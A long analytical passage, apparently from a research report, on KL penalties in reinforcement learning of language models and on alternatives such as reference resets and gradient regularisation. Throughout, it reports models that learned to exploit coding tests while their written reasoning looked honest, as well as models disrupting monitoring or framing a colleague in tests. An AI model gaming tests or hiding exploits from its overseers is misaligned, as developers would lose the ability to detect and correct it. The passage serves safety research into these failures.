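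This is a problem for developers who read the chain of thought to catch exploitation, because they would see what looks like an honest attempt and could find the exploit only in the code. Developers often use a KL penalty partly to keep reasoning readable. Here the reasoning stayed close to ordinary problem-solving but no longer described what the model was doing.

### Why the penalty might have this effect

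The tests score only the code, but the KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. UK AISI suggests that this difference is why a model's reasoning can look like an attempt to solve the problem while its code contains an exploit. Once the model can write the exploit without first planning it in words, its reasoning no longer affects the reward. The penalty then pulls the reasoning back toward what the initial policy would write, while the reward keeps the exploit in the code.

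At β = 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. A penalty this small may still be enough to change the reasoning, because the reward doesn't counteract it.

The explanation holds only if models can exploit a loophole without written reasoning. UK AISI tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several sets of tasks with known loopholes. The models could almost always come up with the exploits without reasoning first. If a loophole does require written reasoning, UK AISI expects the reward to reinforce that reasoning strongly enough to overcome the KL penalty.

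The formula for the penalised optimum complicates this account. Two responses with the same exploiting code earn the same reward whatever their reasoning says, so at the optimum their odds are the same as in the initial policy. Suppose the initial policy writes about cheating in one of every 1,000 responses, and then cheats in half of those. The result depends on how often it cheats after reasoning that looks honest:

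| Cheating after honest-looking reasoning | Open exploits | Unmentioned exploits | Unmentioned share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.05% of responses | 0.20% of responses | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% of responses | 0.01% of responses | 17% |

If training reached the optimum, the penalty would therefore produce mostly unmentioned exploits only when the initial policy's exploits were mostly unmentioned. Measuring how often the models leave exploits unmentioned before training would show whether this condition holds. Real training code may favour unmentioned exploits anyway, because GRPO's usual KL term only weakly counteracts large increases in the probability of a few tokens. It could then penalise a short, surprising piece of code less than a long passage of changed reasoning.

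UK AISI also considers other explanations:

- **Habits from earlier training.** Models may have a strong tendency to write honest-looking solutions, even without a penalty. This could explain Qwen's 70%.
- **Memorisation.** The same three loopholes worked on nearly every problem, so a model could learn to use them automatically. But Olmo learned the same loopholes without the penalty and still wrote about them.
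- **Hidden reasoning.** The model may work out the exploit internally without writing it down. UK AISI would expect such a model to carry its misbehaviour over to other situations more than one that had memorised a trick. The models with unfaithful reasoning did not show much of this.

UK AISI currently favours the explanation based on the penalty, but says more experiments are needed to explain the mechanism clearly. It also measured the KL divergence of the reasoning and the code separately. The reasoning had moved much less from the initial policy in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one that rewarded faithful reasoning. This fits the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because writing openly about cheating would move the reasoning away from the initial policy whatever caused it.

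Models can also learn to exploit tests without saying so when there is no penalty. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from China's Moonshot, on varied coding tasks with loopholes. They used no KL penalty and did not teach the models about the loopholes beforehand. Both models learned to exploit the tests. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, but the researchers never saw Kimi say it was going to cheat. Differences between models can therefore matter as much as the penalty, but the study has no penalised runs for comparison.

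Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a general framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Measurements of this kind on runs with and without a KL penalty could show how much of the unfaithful reasoning comes from the penalty.

### Keeping the penalty but freeing the reasoning

Removing the penalty is the obvious remedy, but a developer may want to keep it for other reasons. UK AISI tried applying it only to the final code and not to the reasoning, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. This supports the idea that the penalty on reasoning tokens was part of the cause, but the remaining unfaithful reasoning needs another explanation.

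In principle, a KL penalty on the code alone could encourage the model to plan exploits openly in its reasoning. The initial policy gives code that exploits the tests a higher probability after reasoning that plans the exploit, so the penalty on that code is smaller. However, when the KL term is in the loss and applies token by token, the training signal for the reasoning doesn't include this reduction.

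UK AISI also kept the KL penalty on all tokens but subtracted 0.5 points whenever the monitor judged the reasoning unfaithful. A successful exploit still earned 4 points. The reasoning became almost completely faithful, which makes exploitation easier to detect, but the model exploited the tests no less often.

The same monitor supplied the training signal and measured the result. A model trained this way might learn to write whatever the monitor accepts, which is another form of reward exploitation. UK AISI is unsure whether training directly for faithful reasoning would have such effects. A different monitor, or people reading a sample of the responses, could check whether the improvement was real.

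### Misbehaviour outside the coding tasks

UK AISI then tested whether the models misbehaved in other situations, such as when they had a chance to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. Models that exploited the coding tests with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often as those with unfaithful reasoning. This was true of models trained without a penalty and of models trained with both a penalty and a reward for faithful reasoning.

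This may be because a model that repeatedly writes out a plan to cheat learns a more general lesson than one that has memorised a trick. If so, a KL penalty would reduce misbehaviour elsewhere but make exploitation harder to see.

The difference may also be partly due to measurement. In their earlier study, Golechha and colleagues warned that misalignment may be harder to detect in models that don't reason openly about their goals. Misalignment rates in that study were low overall and varied between tests. Without a penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had a combined misalignment score of 6.4%, but it misbehaved in 27% of trials of the test about framing a colleague.

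A stronger penalty did not reliably prevent this misbehaviour either. When Golechha and colleagues varied the penalty and the description of the loopholes together, the two highest scores, 8.6% and 4.9%, came from runs with no penalty. The third highest, 4.4%, came from a run with β = 0.1, the strongest penalty they tried.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehaviour of this kind, although their models, trained without a penalty, had learned to exploit tests, and GPT-OSS often said openly that it was cheating. After training, both models tried exploits more often in unfamiliar environments, but they often stopped after trying their first idea, even when a better exploit was available. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward.

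They list the missing penalty among several possible reasons for the lack of wider misbehaviour. UK AISI's results are evidence against this explanation, since its models misbehaved more without a penalty. The two studies also used different tasks, and Golechha and colleagues told their models about the loopholes in advance, either in the prompt or through earlier training. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that this may have led the models to treat exploitation as a sign of bad character, which could affect their behaviour elsewhere.

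### Whether larger training runs would show the same effect

UK AISI calls its investigation preliminary. It used only three loopholes, which were easy to exploit and worked across the training problems. Training on more varied or difficult loopholes might force a model to reason about each one in writing, in which case the reward would reinforce reasoning that describes the exploit. Developers may also remove the easiest loopholes before training.

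On the other hand, Anthropic had found the same loopholes in environments it used to train its own models, so they are not purely artificial. More capable models may also be able to carry out harder exploits without writing down a plan. UK AISI doesn't know whether the leading companies use a KL penalty in this kind of training, so it can't estimate how likely the effect is in their models.

It recommends that companies disclose any KL penalty on reasoning tokens if they say they don't train on the chain of thought. The penalty changes what the model writes in its reasoning even if the developer never scores that reasoning directly.

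## What published training recipes do with the penalty

Leading AI companies rarely publish their RL settings. Developers of open models often do, and some explain why they kept or dropped the KL penalty. Their reports show that training without the penalty can produce strong reasoning models. The reports contain much less evidence about reward exploitation, because few developers vary the penalty on its own and they mostly judge success by benchmark scores.

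### DAPO dropped the penalty without testing it alone

In March 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, a training recipe that several later projects borrowed from. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 mathematics problems. The KL term gets one short paragraph, where they write that RL from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model. A model learning to write long chains of thought can move a long way from where it began, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.

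They also made several other changes to GRPO and added them one at a time. These are the scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| Penalise responses gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token in the batch equal weight | 42% |
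| Replace questions whose 16 responses all get the same score | 50% |

Yu and colleagues passed DeepSeek's score of 47% with a model of the same size and half as many training steps. But the table has no row for removing the KL term, and they do not specify whether the 30% baseline included one.

The comparison with DeepSeek is also inconclusive. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001 for its 32-billion-parameter model, so a model trained with a penalty of that size can score 17 points above the GRPO baseline in *DAPO*. The remaining 3-point difference could come from the training problems, the length limits or any of the changes in the table.

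### DeepSeek saw the same drift and kept a penalty

DeepSeek responded to the same drift by resetting the reference policy, about 25 times over R1-Zero's run, instead of dropping the penalty.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for adding the KL term to the loss, as GRPO does, instead of subtracting it from the reward at each token. Subtracting it penalises the total divergence of a response, which may discourage long ones. If the log ratio averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.04, a 1,000-token response loses 0.4 points of reward and a 10,000-token response loses 4. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, but this penalty is a drawback for developers who want the chain of thought to grow.

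The two recipes differ less in their protection against exploitation than they appear to, because a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 would seldom stop a policy from adopting an exploit it had found.

### Eleven recipes from 2025 and 2026

Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1 as projects that removed the penalty. He attributes this to longer RL runs, rewards that are less prone to over-optimisation, and the further exploration that removing the penalty allows. He also warns that a report may leave out techniques its developers used, so nobody can tell from such lists how common the practice is.

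Several other papers give reasons for how they handle the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight processors. *Magistral* (2025) describes the reasoning models of the French company Mistral. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for an Indian education company to answer university entrance exam questions. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes a small model trained to choose how long to reason.

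Recipes that keep a penalty include those for unusually long training runs (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025), models that take images as well as text (*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025; *APO*, 2025), materials for catalysis (*CatalyticMLLM*, 2026), and peer review of scientific papers (*ReviewGuard*, 2026).

| Date | Recipe | β | Reference policy | Task and reward | Main stated reason |
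|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Reset every 400 steps | Mostly rule-based | Balance exploration and stability |
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | 0 | None | Mathematics, exact match | Long reasoning moves far from the start |
| March 2025 | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 0 | None | Mathematics, rule-based | A fixed checker doesn't depend on familiar text |
| April 2025 | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning* | 0.0001 was enough | Initial policy | Spatial questions, with a length reward | Prevent collapse |
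| June 2025 | *Magistral* | 0 | None | Correctness, format and language | The policy diverges anyway, and a second model is costly |
| June 2025 | *APO* | Weaker on hard problems | Initial policy | Reasoning about images | Keep training stable |
| July 2025 | *Scaling Up RL* | Above 0 | Reset periodically | Varied reasoning tasks | Stability and variety |
| May 2026 | Rastogi and colleagues | 0 | None | Exam questions, rule-based | Too little memory |
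| May 2026 | *CatalyticMLLM* | Above 0 | Model after supervised training | Catalytic materials | Preserve language and format, prevent exploitation |
| June 2026 | *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | Model after supervised training | Peer review | Prevent over-optimisation |
| August 2026 | Kassenaar and colleagues | 0 | None | Mathematics, exact match adjusted for length | Free the model to explore |

All five recipes without a penalty use fixed rules to decide whether an answer is correct. They are therefore poor precedents for dropping the penalty when training against a judge or a reward model, though some of their reasons for dropping it may still apply.

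### "The policy moves far anyway"

*DAPO* and *Magistral* both rely on the observation that training for long reasoning moves the policy far from its starting point. *Magistral* adds that this happens under GRPO even with the penalty in place, which is good evidence that the penalty is weak at the values of β people use. This evidence doesn't show that a stronger penalty would be equally ineffective, or that moving so far from the initial policy is harmless.

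Some divergence from the initial policy is clearly necessary. Yu and colleagues saw almost no checking or backtracking early in training, and both became common later. But better accuracy alone requires little divergence, and most of the divergence in a long training run comes from changes in how the model writes.

When a judge scores the answers, the score may become less reliable as the policy's writing changes. This was the original argument for the penalty, and it makes a large shift from the initial policy a reason for concern. An exact check of the answer does not become less reliable just because the writing changes.

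A large change also isn't a sign of better reasoning when the reward is the probability of a stored answer. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof experiments, the chains of thought collapsed under this kind of reward.

### "A fixed checker doesn't go out of date"

Liu, Chen and colleagues give the most careful argument for removing the penalty. They remove it only when the reward comes from a rule-based checker, which, unlike a reward model, does not rely on the text resembling its training data. They add that removing the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve results.

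Such a checker can still contain errors, and *DAPO* has an example. To avoid errors in parsing complicated expressions, the researchers had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem states that the answer has the form k − m√n and requires the policy to give k + m + n, which is 19. A policy that wrongly derives 10 − 3√6 also answers 19 and earns full reward.

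The checker in *Aryabhata 2* has a more exploitable gap. It accepts a numerical answer within 1% of the correct one or within 0.01 of it, whichever margin is larger. The second margin is far too wide for very small quantities. If a physics question asks for the charge of an electron in coulombs, which has a magnitude of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, the checker accepts 0. A policy could learn to answer 0 whenever it expects a tiny number. Rastogi and colleagues do not report that theirs did, but the example shows that a rule-based checker can still accept wrong answers.

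The argument fails when a language model judges whether an answer is correct, even if the model sees the stored answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* points out that with a model-based checker, the policy can again exploit the reward, as it can a learned reward.

A developer who dropped the KL penalty because the checker was a fixed program would need a new reason after adding a language model to the checker. This can be easy to overlook when the model is only a backup. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a language model rechecks the answers that a program rejects. The hybrid recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the program alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. But those figures come from a fixed set of responses, and during RL the policy can learn to write more of the wrong answers that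 the backup model accepts.

### "A second model costs too much"

Rastogi and colleagues dropped the penalty because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of their two H100 GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of their 21-billion-parameter model would take about 42 gigabytes. Their choice is therefore not evidence of whether the penalty would have helped.

The memory used by a second copy of the model may also have been avoidable. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 0.15% of the total. Switching off the added weights restores the initial policy, so one copy can supply the probabilities for both the initial policy and the model being trained. This still requires running the model once more on each response, which takes time but little extra memory. DeepSeek, which trained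 all of its model's weights, saved memory by moving each model off the processors when a stage of the training step no longer needed it.

A reference model takes the same resources whatever kind of reward the run uses, but the reward affects whether the run needs an extra model to provide the reference. A run with a separate judge already loads a second model. If that judge is an unmodified copy of the initial policy, as in half of the runs by Ackermann and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, the same copy can also serve as the reference. If the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to a stored answer, the run needs no judge, so a reference model would be the only extra model.

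### "The penalty restricts exploration"

Kassenaar and colleagues trained their policy to begin each response with one of three words, committing it to little, brief or long reasoning. The initial model never did this unprompted. They argue that a penalty toward a model that rarely answers quickly would hold back the behaviour they wanted. Their policy cut the average response on 500 competition problems from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

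The experiment used β = 0 throughout, so it doesn't show what effect a penalty would have had. Suppose the initial model began a response with the desired word once in a million times. Training it to do so almost every time adds about 14 nats to the KL divergence from the initial model. With β = 0.001, that lowers the reward by 0.014, which is negligible next to the roughly 1 point for a correct answer. With β = 0.1, it lowers the reward by 1.4, more than a correct answer earns. The penalty's effect on exploration therefore depends heavily on β, and the small values in many recipes restrict exploration very little.

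Kassenaar and colleagues also cite *DAPO* for the claim that the penalty can be counterproductive in long reasoning runs. *DAPO* says only that the penalty is unnecessary, and it reports no experiment that could show harm.

*APO* compares models trained with and without the penalty. The model without it reasoned better at most training steps, but its performance later declined while the penalised model's kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting. In another run, exploitation might explain a late decline equally well, and a benchmark curve alone can't show which is the cause.

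*APO* weakens the penalty for correct responses to hard problems, where the policy has most to learn. This is reasonable when an exact check decides what counts as correct, but it would be risky with a judge. If the policy can hardly ever solve a problem, a high-scoring response is more likely to be an exploit, and this method would weaken the penalty on it.

Varying the penalty by type of task makes more sense than choosing one β for all of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single RL stage. Fixed rules score the first two, while a language model grades general requests against criteria written for each prompt. In a run like this, developers could use a weak penalty where a program checks the answer and a stronger one where a model does.

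### Recipes that keep the penalty

The most common reason for keeping the KL penalty is training stability. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning* reports that training easily collapsed without a KL term, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suggest that their spatial questions may be unusual in this respect. At that β, before any rescaling of rewards, one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of KL divergence, so a penalty can be strong enough to stabilize training but far too weak to discourage an exploit.

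In the same project, the policy did exploit the reward. It earned high rewards by giving an answer after an empty reasoning section. The researchers added a reward for length, but the policy sometimes earned that by adding more empty sections. They concluded that they needed a better reward.

*Scaling Up RL* credits the penalty with stability and with keeping the policy's responses varied. It also mentions protection against "overfitting to spurious reward signals", which is close to the traditional argument. But its recipe occasionally resets the reference policy, because otherwise the penalty can come to dominate the loss and stop the policy from improving. Any exploit the policy learned before a reset becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then helps preserve it.

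The two recipes from mid-2026 are more explicit about exploitation. *ReviewGuard* uses a β of 0.1, a hundred times DeepSeek's value, to prevent over-optimisation. It describes its results as exploratory because the researchers did not use their validation procedure to choose the final model.

*CatalyticMLLM* lists "exploitative outputs" among the problems its penalty should prevent, but the formula it gives would not prevent them. The formula adds the average log ratio of the sampled tokens directly to the loss. This is k1 in the loss, the version whose gradient does not depend on the reference policy and contributes only noise. Unless the code differs from the formula, this recipe belongs with those that have no penalty.

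### What a strong result can hide

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the model has no access to the answer key, so a policy can't reach 50% by exploiting the checker. The results from *DAPO* and from Liu, Chen and colleagues are therefore solid evidence that a model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems without a KL penalty.

The AIME scores are not evidence that those policies did not exploit their rewards in training. AIME checks only final answers, so it cannot detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. Mathematics with whole-number answers also offers fewer opportunities for exploitation than programming does. Developers also tend to publish the run that worked. If an earlier run failed because the policy exploited its reward, they may have corrected the reward and started again.

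When Rastogi and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, their model often explained its answers too little to help a student. To correct this, they began multiplying the reward by a format score. To earn the full format score, the final answer must have at least 500 characters and make up between 30% and 70% of the response. Students probably get longer explanations as a result, but a policy could also earn the score by padding, since the formula only counts characters.

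Yu and colleagues report another warning sign, which is that reward on the training problems rose steadily but often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation set. They interpret this as overfitting, and it may well be, but a policy that had found errors in the checker would produce the same pattern as one that had memorised answers. Reading a sample of the highly rewarded responses, or scoring them with a stricter checker, could distinguish the two.

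## Other ways to restrain the update

A fixed KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, whether or not the move would be harmful. Some alternatives update the reference policy during training, some steer training away from parts of the reward that are probably wrong, and some restrain only suspicious responses. Developers who drop the KL term can still use clipping and early stopping.

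### Moving the reference policy

A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference policy, which resets the KL penalty to zero. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues usually did this every 200 steps.

Suppose each stage between resets reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(R/β), up to normalisation. The second stage starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages the policy is

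π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)^k = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / (β/k) )

The policy after k stages is also the optimum of a single run with weight β/k. For example, two stages with β = 1 end at the same policy as one run with β = 0.5. An exploit that scores the same as the honest answer still keeps its initial share of accepted answers.

If the exploit scores slightly higher than the honest answer, though, its advantage compounds, because resets limit how far the policy moves in each stage but not in total. With β = 0.3 and an exploit that scores 0.05 more, each stage multiplies the odds of the exploit over the honest answer by 1.18. Ten stages multiply them by 5.3 and fifty by about 4,200.

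Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why that freedom helps learning. They construct a case in which the initial policy gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. Ordinary gradient training then makes that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. This can happen when a common, slightly worse response gains probability first. A penalty toward the initial policy doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy counteracts the drop only after the best response has become rare.

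With resets, the penalty can be strong in every stage, and the small improvements still add up to the maximum reward. If each stage gets close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts every policy along the way gives a top-scoring response at least half as often as the initial policy did. But the theory takes the reward as given, so an exploit that earns the top score counts as a best response. The theorem guarantees convergence to the maximum proxy reward, which the original penalty was meant to prevent when the reward has errors.

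### A better true reward from the same theoretical optimum

Given the β/k result, resets should do nothing that a smaller β can't. Ackermann and colleagues found otherwise when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The gold grader was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train the proxy reward models. It also judged how often each policy's summaries beat the reference summaries:

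| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried six values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference, and none matched the gold scores of the runs with resets. They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06. In theory, the two should share an optimum after five stages. Around step 1,200 they had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Keeping the initial policy as the reference and lowering β at each stage, to β/2, then β/3 and so on, worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

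They propose that resets help by changing where training ends up among policies with similar proxy rewards. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient was large at the start of each stage, while the reward climbed, and shrank after the reward levelled off. The policy also became less sensitive to small random changes in its weights, and the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. Each new stage then started from a region where the reward was more reliable. Longer stages gave better results, which fits this explanation, but required more computation.

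Frequent resets may also have helped because of how the training code implements the KL penalty. The β/k result assumes an exact penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues put the k3 estimator in the loss. Its gradient is close to the intended one only while the policy is near the reference, and frequent resets keep it there. Ackermann and colleagues did not test whether a fixed reference with a correct gradient would have done as well.

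Resets did not help Qwen2.5 1.5B, which won 82.5% of comparisons without them and 82.0% with them. They also made little difference to DPO, raising its win rate by one or two points on the Qwen models and lowering it slightly on the Pythia models. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets do little for DPO because it has no separate reward model whose errors training could avoid.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

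Reasoning researchers adopted resets for a different reason, to stop the penalty from dominating the loss. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reasoning runs, as an example. *Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, describes a similar recipe in detail.

NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. The tasks were mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, and the KL coefficient β was 0.0001. Scores on validation problems became unstable toward the end of the first run. When the researchers extended that run without resetting the reference policy, the score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply. After they reset the policy and continued with the same settings, validation scores improved again. Over all eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming.

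This shows that a stalled run can recover, but not that moving the reference caused the recovery. NVIDIA cleared the optimiser's stored state at the same time, which can change training on its own. It also made other changes between runs, including new data, larger groups of responses and a penalty for responses that never ended. The researchers did not measure exploitation, so the drop on Codeforces could reflect exploited tests, lost ability or instability.

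*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses resets with a reward that favours short reasoning. If the policy changes too fast under this reward, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. A KL penalty toward a regularly updated reference makes the policy change more gradually, but it can't rule out this failure, because many small updates can also lead the policy to stop reasoning.

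### Why a sharp peak suggests an error

If resets work by leading training to flat regions, a developer could aim for those regions directly. Gradient regularisation does this by penalising the size of the training gradient. Ackermann and colleagues justify it with an argument in three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient favours flat optima, where small changes to the model's weights barely change the reward.
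2. At a flat optimum, small changes to the policy's responses also barely change the reward.
3. The true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, so if the proxy reward changes abruptly, the proxy is wrong.

For the third step they prove a lower bound on the reward model's error. Call two responses close if they lie within a distance δ, and suppose the true reward can differ by at most Lδ between them. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are close but have proxy scores more than K apart. The reward model's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the loss of a perfect reward model by at least

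2 · [ σ(K) − σ(Lδ) ]² · P

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preferring one response. With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the reward model predicts a preference of at least 95% for one of two responses that people would choose between no more unevenly than 62% to 38%. If 10% of pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 0.022.

### The update step by step

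Computing the exact gradient of the penalty would be expensive, so the code estimates it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Generate responses, score them and compute the gradient g of the training loss.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance in the direction of g, by ε · g. This is a step backwards, toward higher loss.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at the shifted weights, using the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

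If g′ is smaller than g, the slope is getting steeper in the direction of training, and the correction shortens the step. If g′ is larger, the slope is levelling off, and the correction lengthens the step. The correction therefore discourages the policy from climbing the steep sides of a narrow peak. For a model with a single weight, if g = 2, g′ = 1.99, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, the correction is −0.1, so the update uses 1.9 instead of 2. In the reasoning experiments, γ and ε were equal, at 0.001, so the update used g′ alone, apart from limits on gradient size.

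Gradient regularisation adds little time when generating text takes up most of each training step. In the MATH experiments, on eight GH200 processors, the update took 150 milliseconds with gradient regularisation and 60 without, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step took about 1% longer. The method needs no reference model. Reusing the responses from step 1 worked better than generating new ones at the shifted weights, though the researchers checked this with only one run per setting.

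### Results on AlpacaFarm

Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models, then judged how often the policies' responses beat reference responses. The researchers tuned the strength of each restraint and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training:

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
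|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, training a new reward model each time. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every run, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets beat gradient regularisation once, by 42.4% to 40.2%, in the run with the most accurate reward model. The advantage of gradient regularisation was largest when the reward model was weak, as one would expect if it works by avoiding the reward model's errors.

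GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences and served as the final judge, so a policy that exploited its biases would have counted as an improvement. The GSM8K experiment is stronger evidence for the method because it measured accuracy with an exact check.

### Flat errors and sharp truths

The proof covers policies that choose continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint, with normally distributed noise. A language model chooses discrete tokens, and the proof relies on a distance between responses, which has no obvious definition for text. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but in mathematics the true reward can still change abruptly between responses with similar meanings. Nearly identical reasoning may lead to answers of 19 and 20, only one of which is correct, so a sharp change in the reward is accurate.

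Reward errors can also occur where the reward is flat. If a policy learns to disable a test file, many variants of the same code will earn full marks on many problems, so small changes to the policy may not affect the reward at all. Gradient regularisation would not discourage this exploit, and a developer could wrongly take the small gradient as reassurance. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even encourage exploitation in such cases, though they did not observe this. They tested a judge and simple format rewards, but not coding environments with loopholes.

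### Penalising responses that look unusual to the reward model

A KL penalty penalizes any change in token probabilities, including harmless changes in wording. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead measure how unusual the reward model's internal representation of a response is, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and then computes the score from that list. Training rewards it for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the text. Miao and colleagues collect the representations of responses from the initial policy and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the Mahalanobis distance of each new response s:

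√[ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ]

This distance measures how many standard deviations the response is from the mean. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 0.5 in both has a distance of about 5, almost entirely because of the second number. Miao and colleagues call the penalty IBL.

The idea came from observing that when GPT-4 flagged a trained policy's response as overcautious, off-target or repetitive, the response usually lay far from the initial policy's responses in InfoRM's latent space. The same pattern appeared with four language models on fifteen datasets.

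They then trained policies against InfoRM with either IBL or a KL penalty, and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Policy | Requests for help: won / lost | Safety-related prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
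| Llama 3 8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

IBL's advantage over KL was large on requests for help. InfoRM alone showed no visible exploitation on those prompts, so most of the advantage probably comes from IBL restricting learning less than KL does. IBL and KL were much closer on the safety-related prompts, where exploitation was more common.

Another comparison favours the KL penalty more than the paper's emphasis suggests. On the safety-related prompts, where exploitation was common, adding a KL penalty helped Qwen more than improving the reward model did. Qwen trained with InfoRM and no penalty won 69.7% of comparisons and lost 5.9% against Qwen trained with an ordinary reward model and no penalty. When the ordinary reward model was combined with a KL penalty, the InfoRM policy won only 29.7% and lost 37.8%.

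IBL still measures distance from the initial policy, so a new and correct line of reasoning could look just as unusual as an exploit. It can also miss exploits. If the reward model can't distinguish a bad response from a good one, their representations may be similar, and then IBL will penalize neither.

### Penalising only suspicious samples

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) keep the KL penalty but apply it to only about 10% of samples. They work with image generators, which learn to score well on a narrow reward by producing noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

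*GARDO* finds suspicious samples by ranking each batch of images by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the proxy reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus their average of 0.35, or 0.60. Only the images with the highest scores incur the KL penalty. *GARDO* also resets the reference policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. It gives larger updates to good images that differ from others in their group.

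In one task, the proxy reward measured whether the image contained the requested text. In the other, it measured whether the image contained the right objects in the right arrangement. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, serves as a second grader of image quality:

| Training | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
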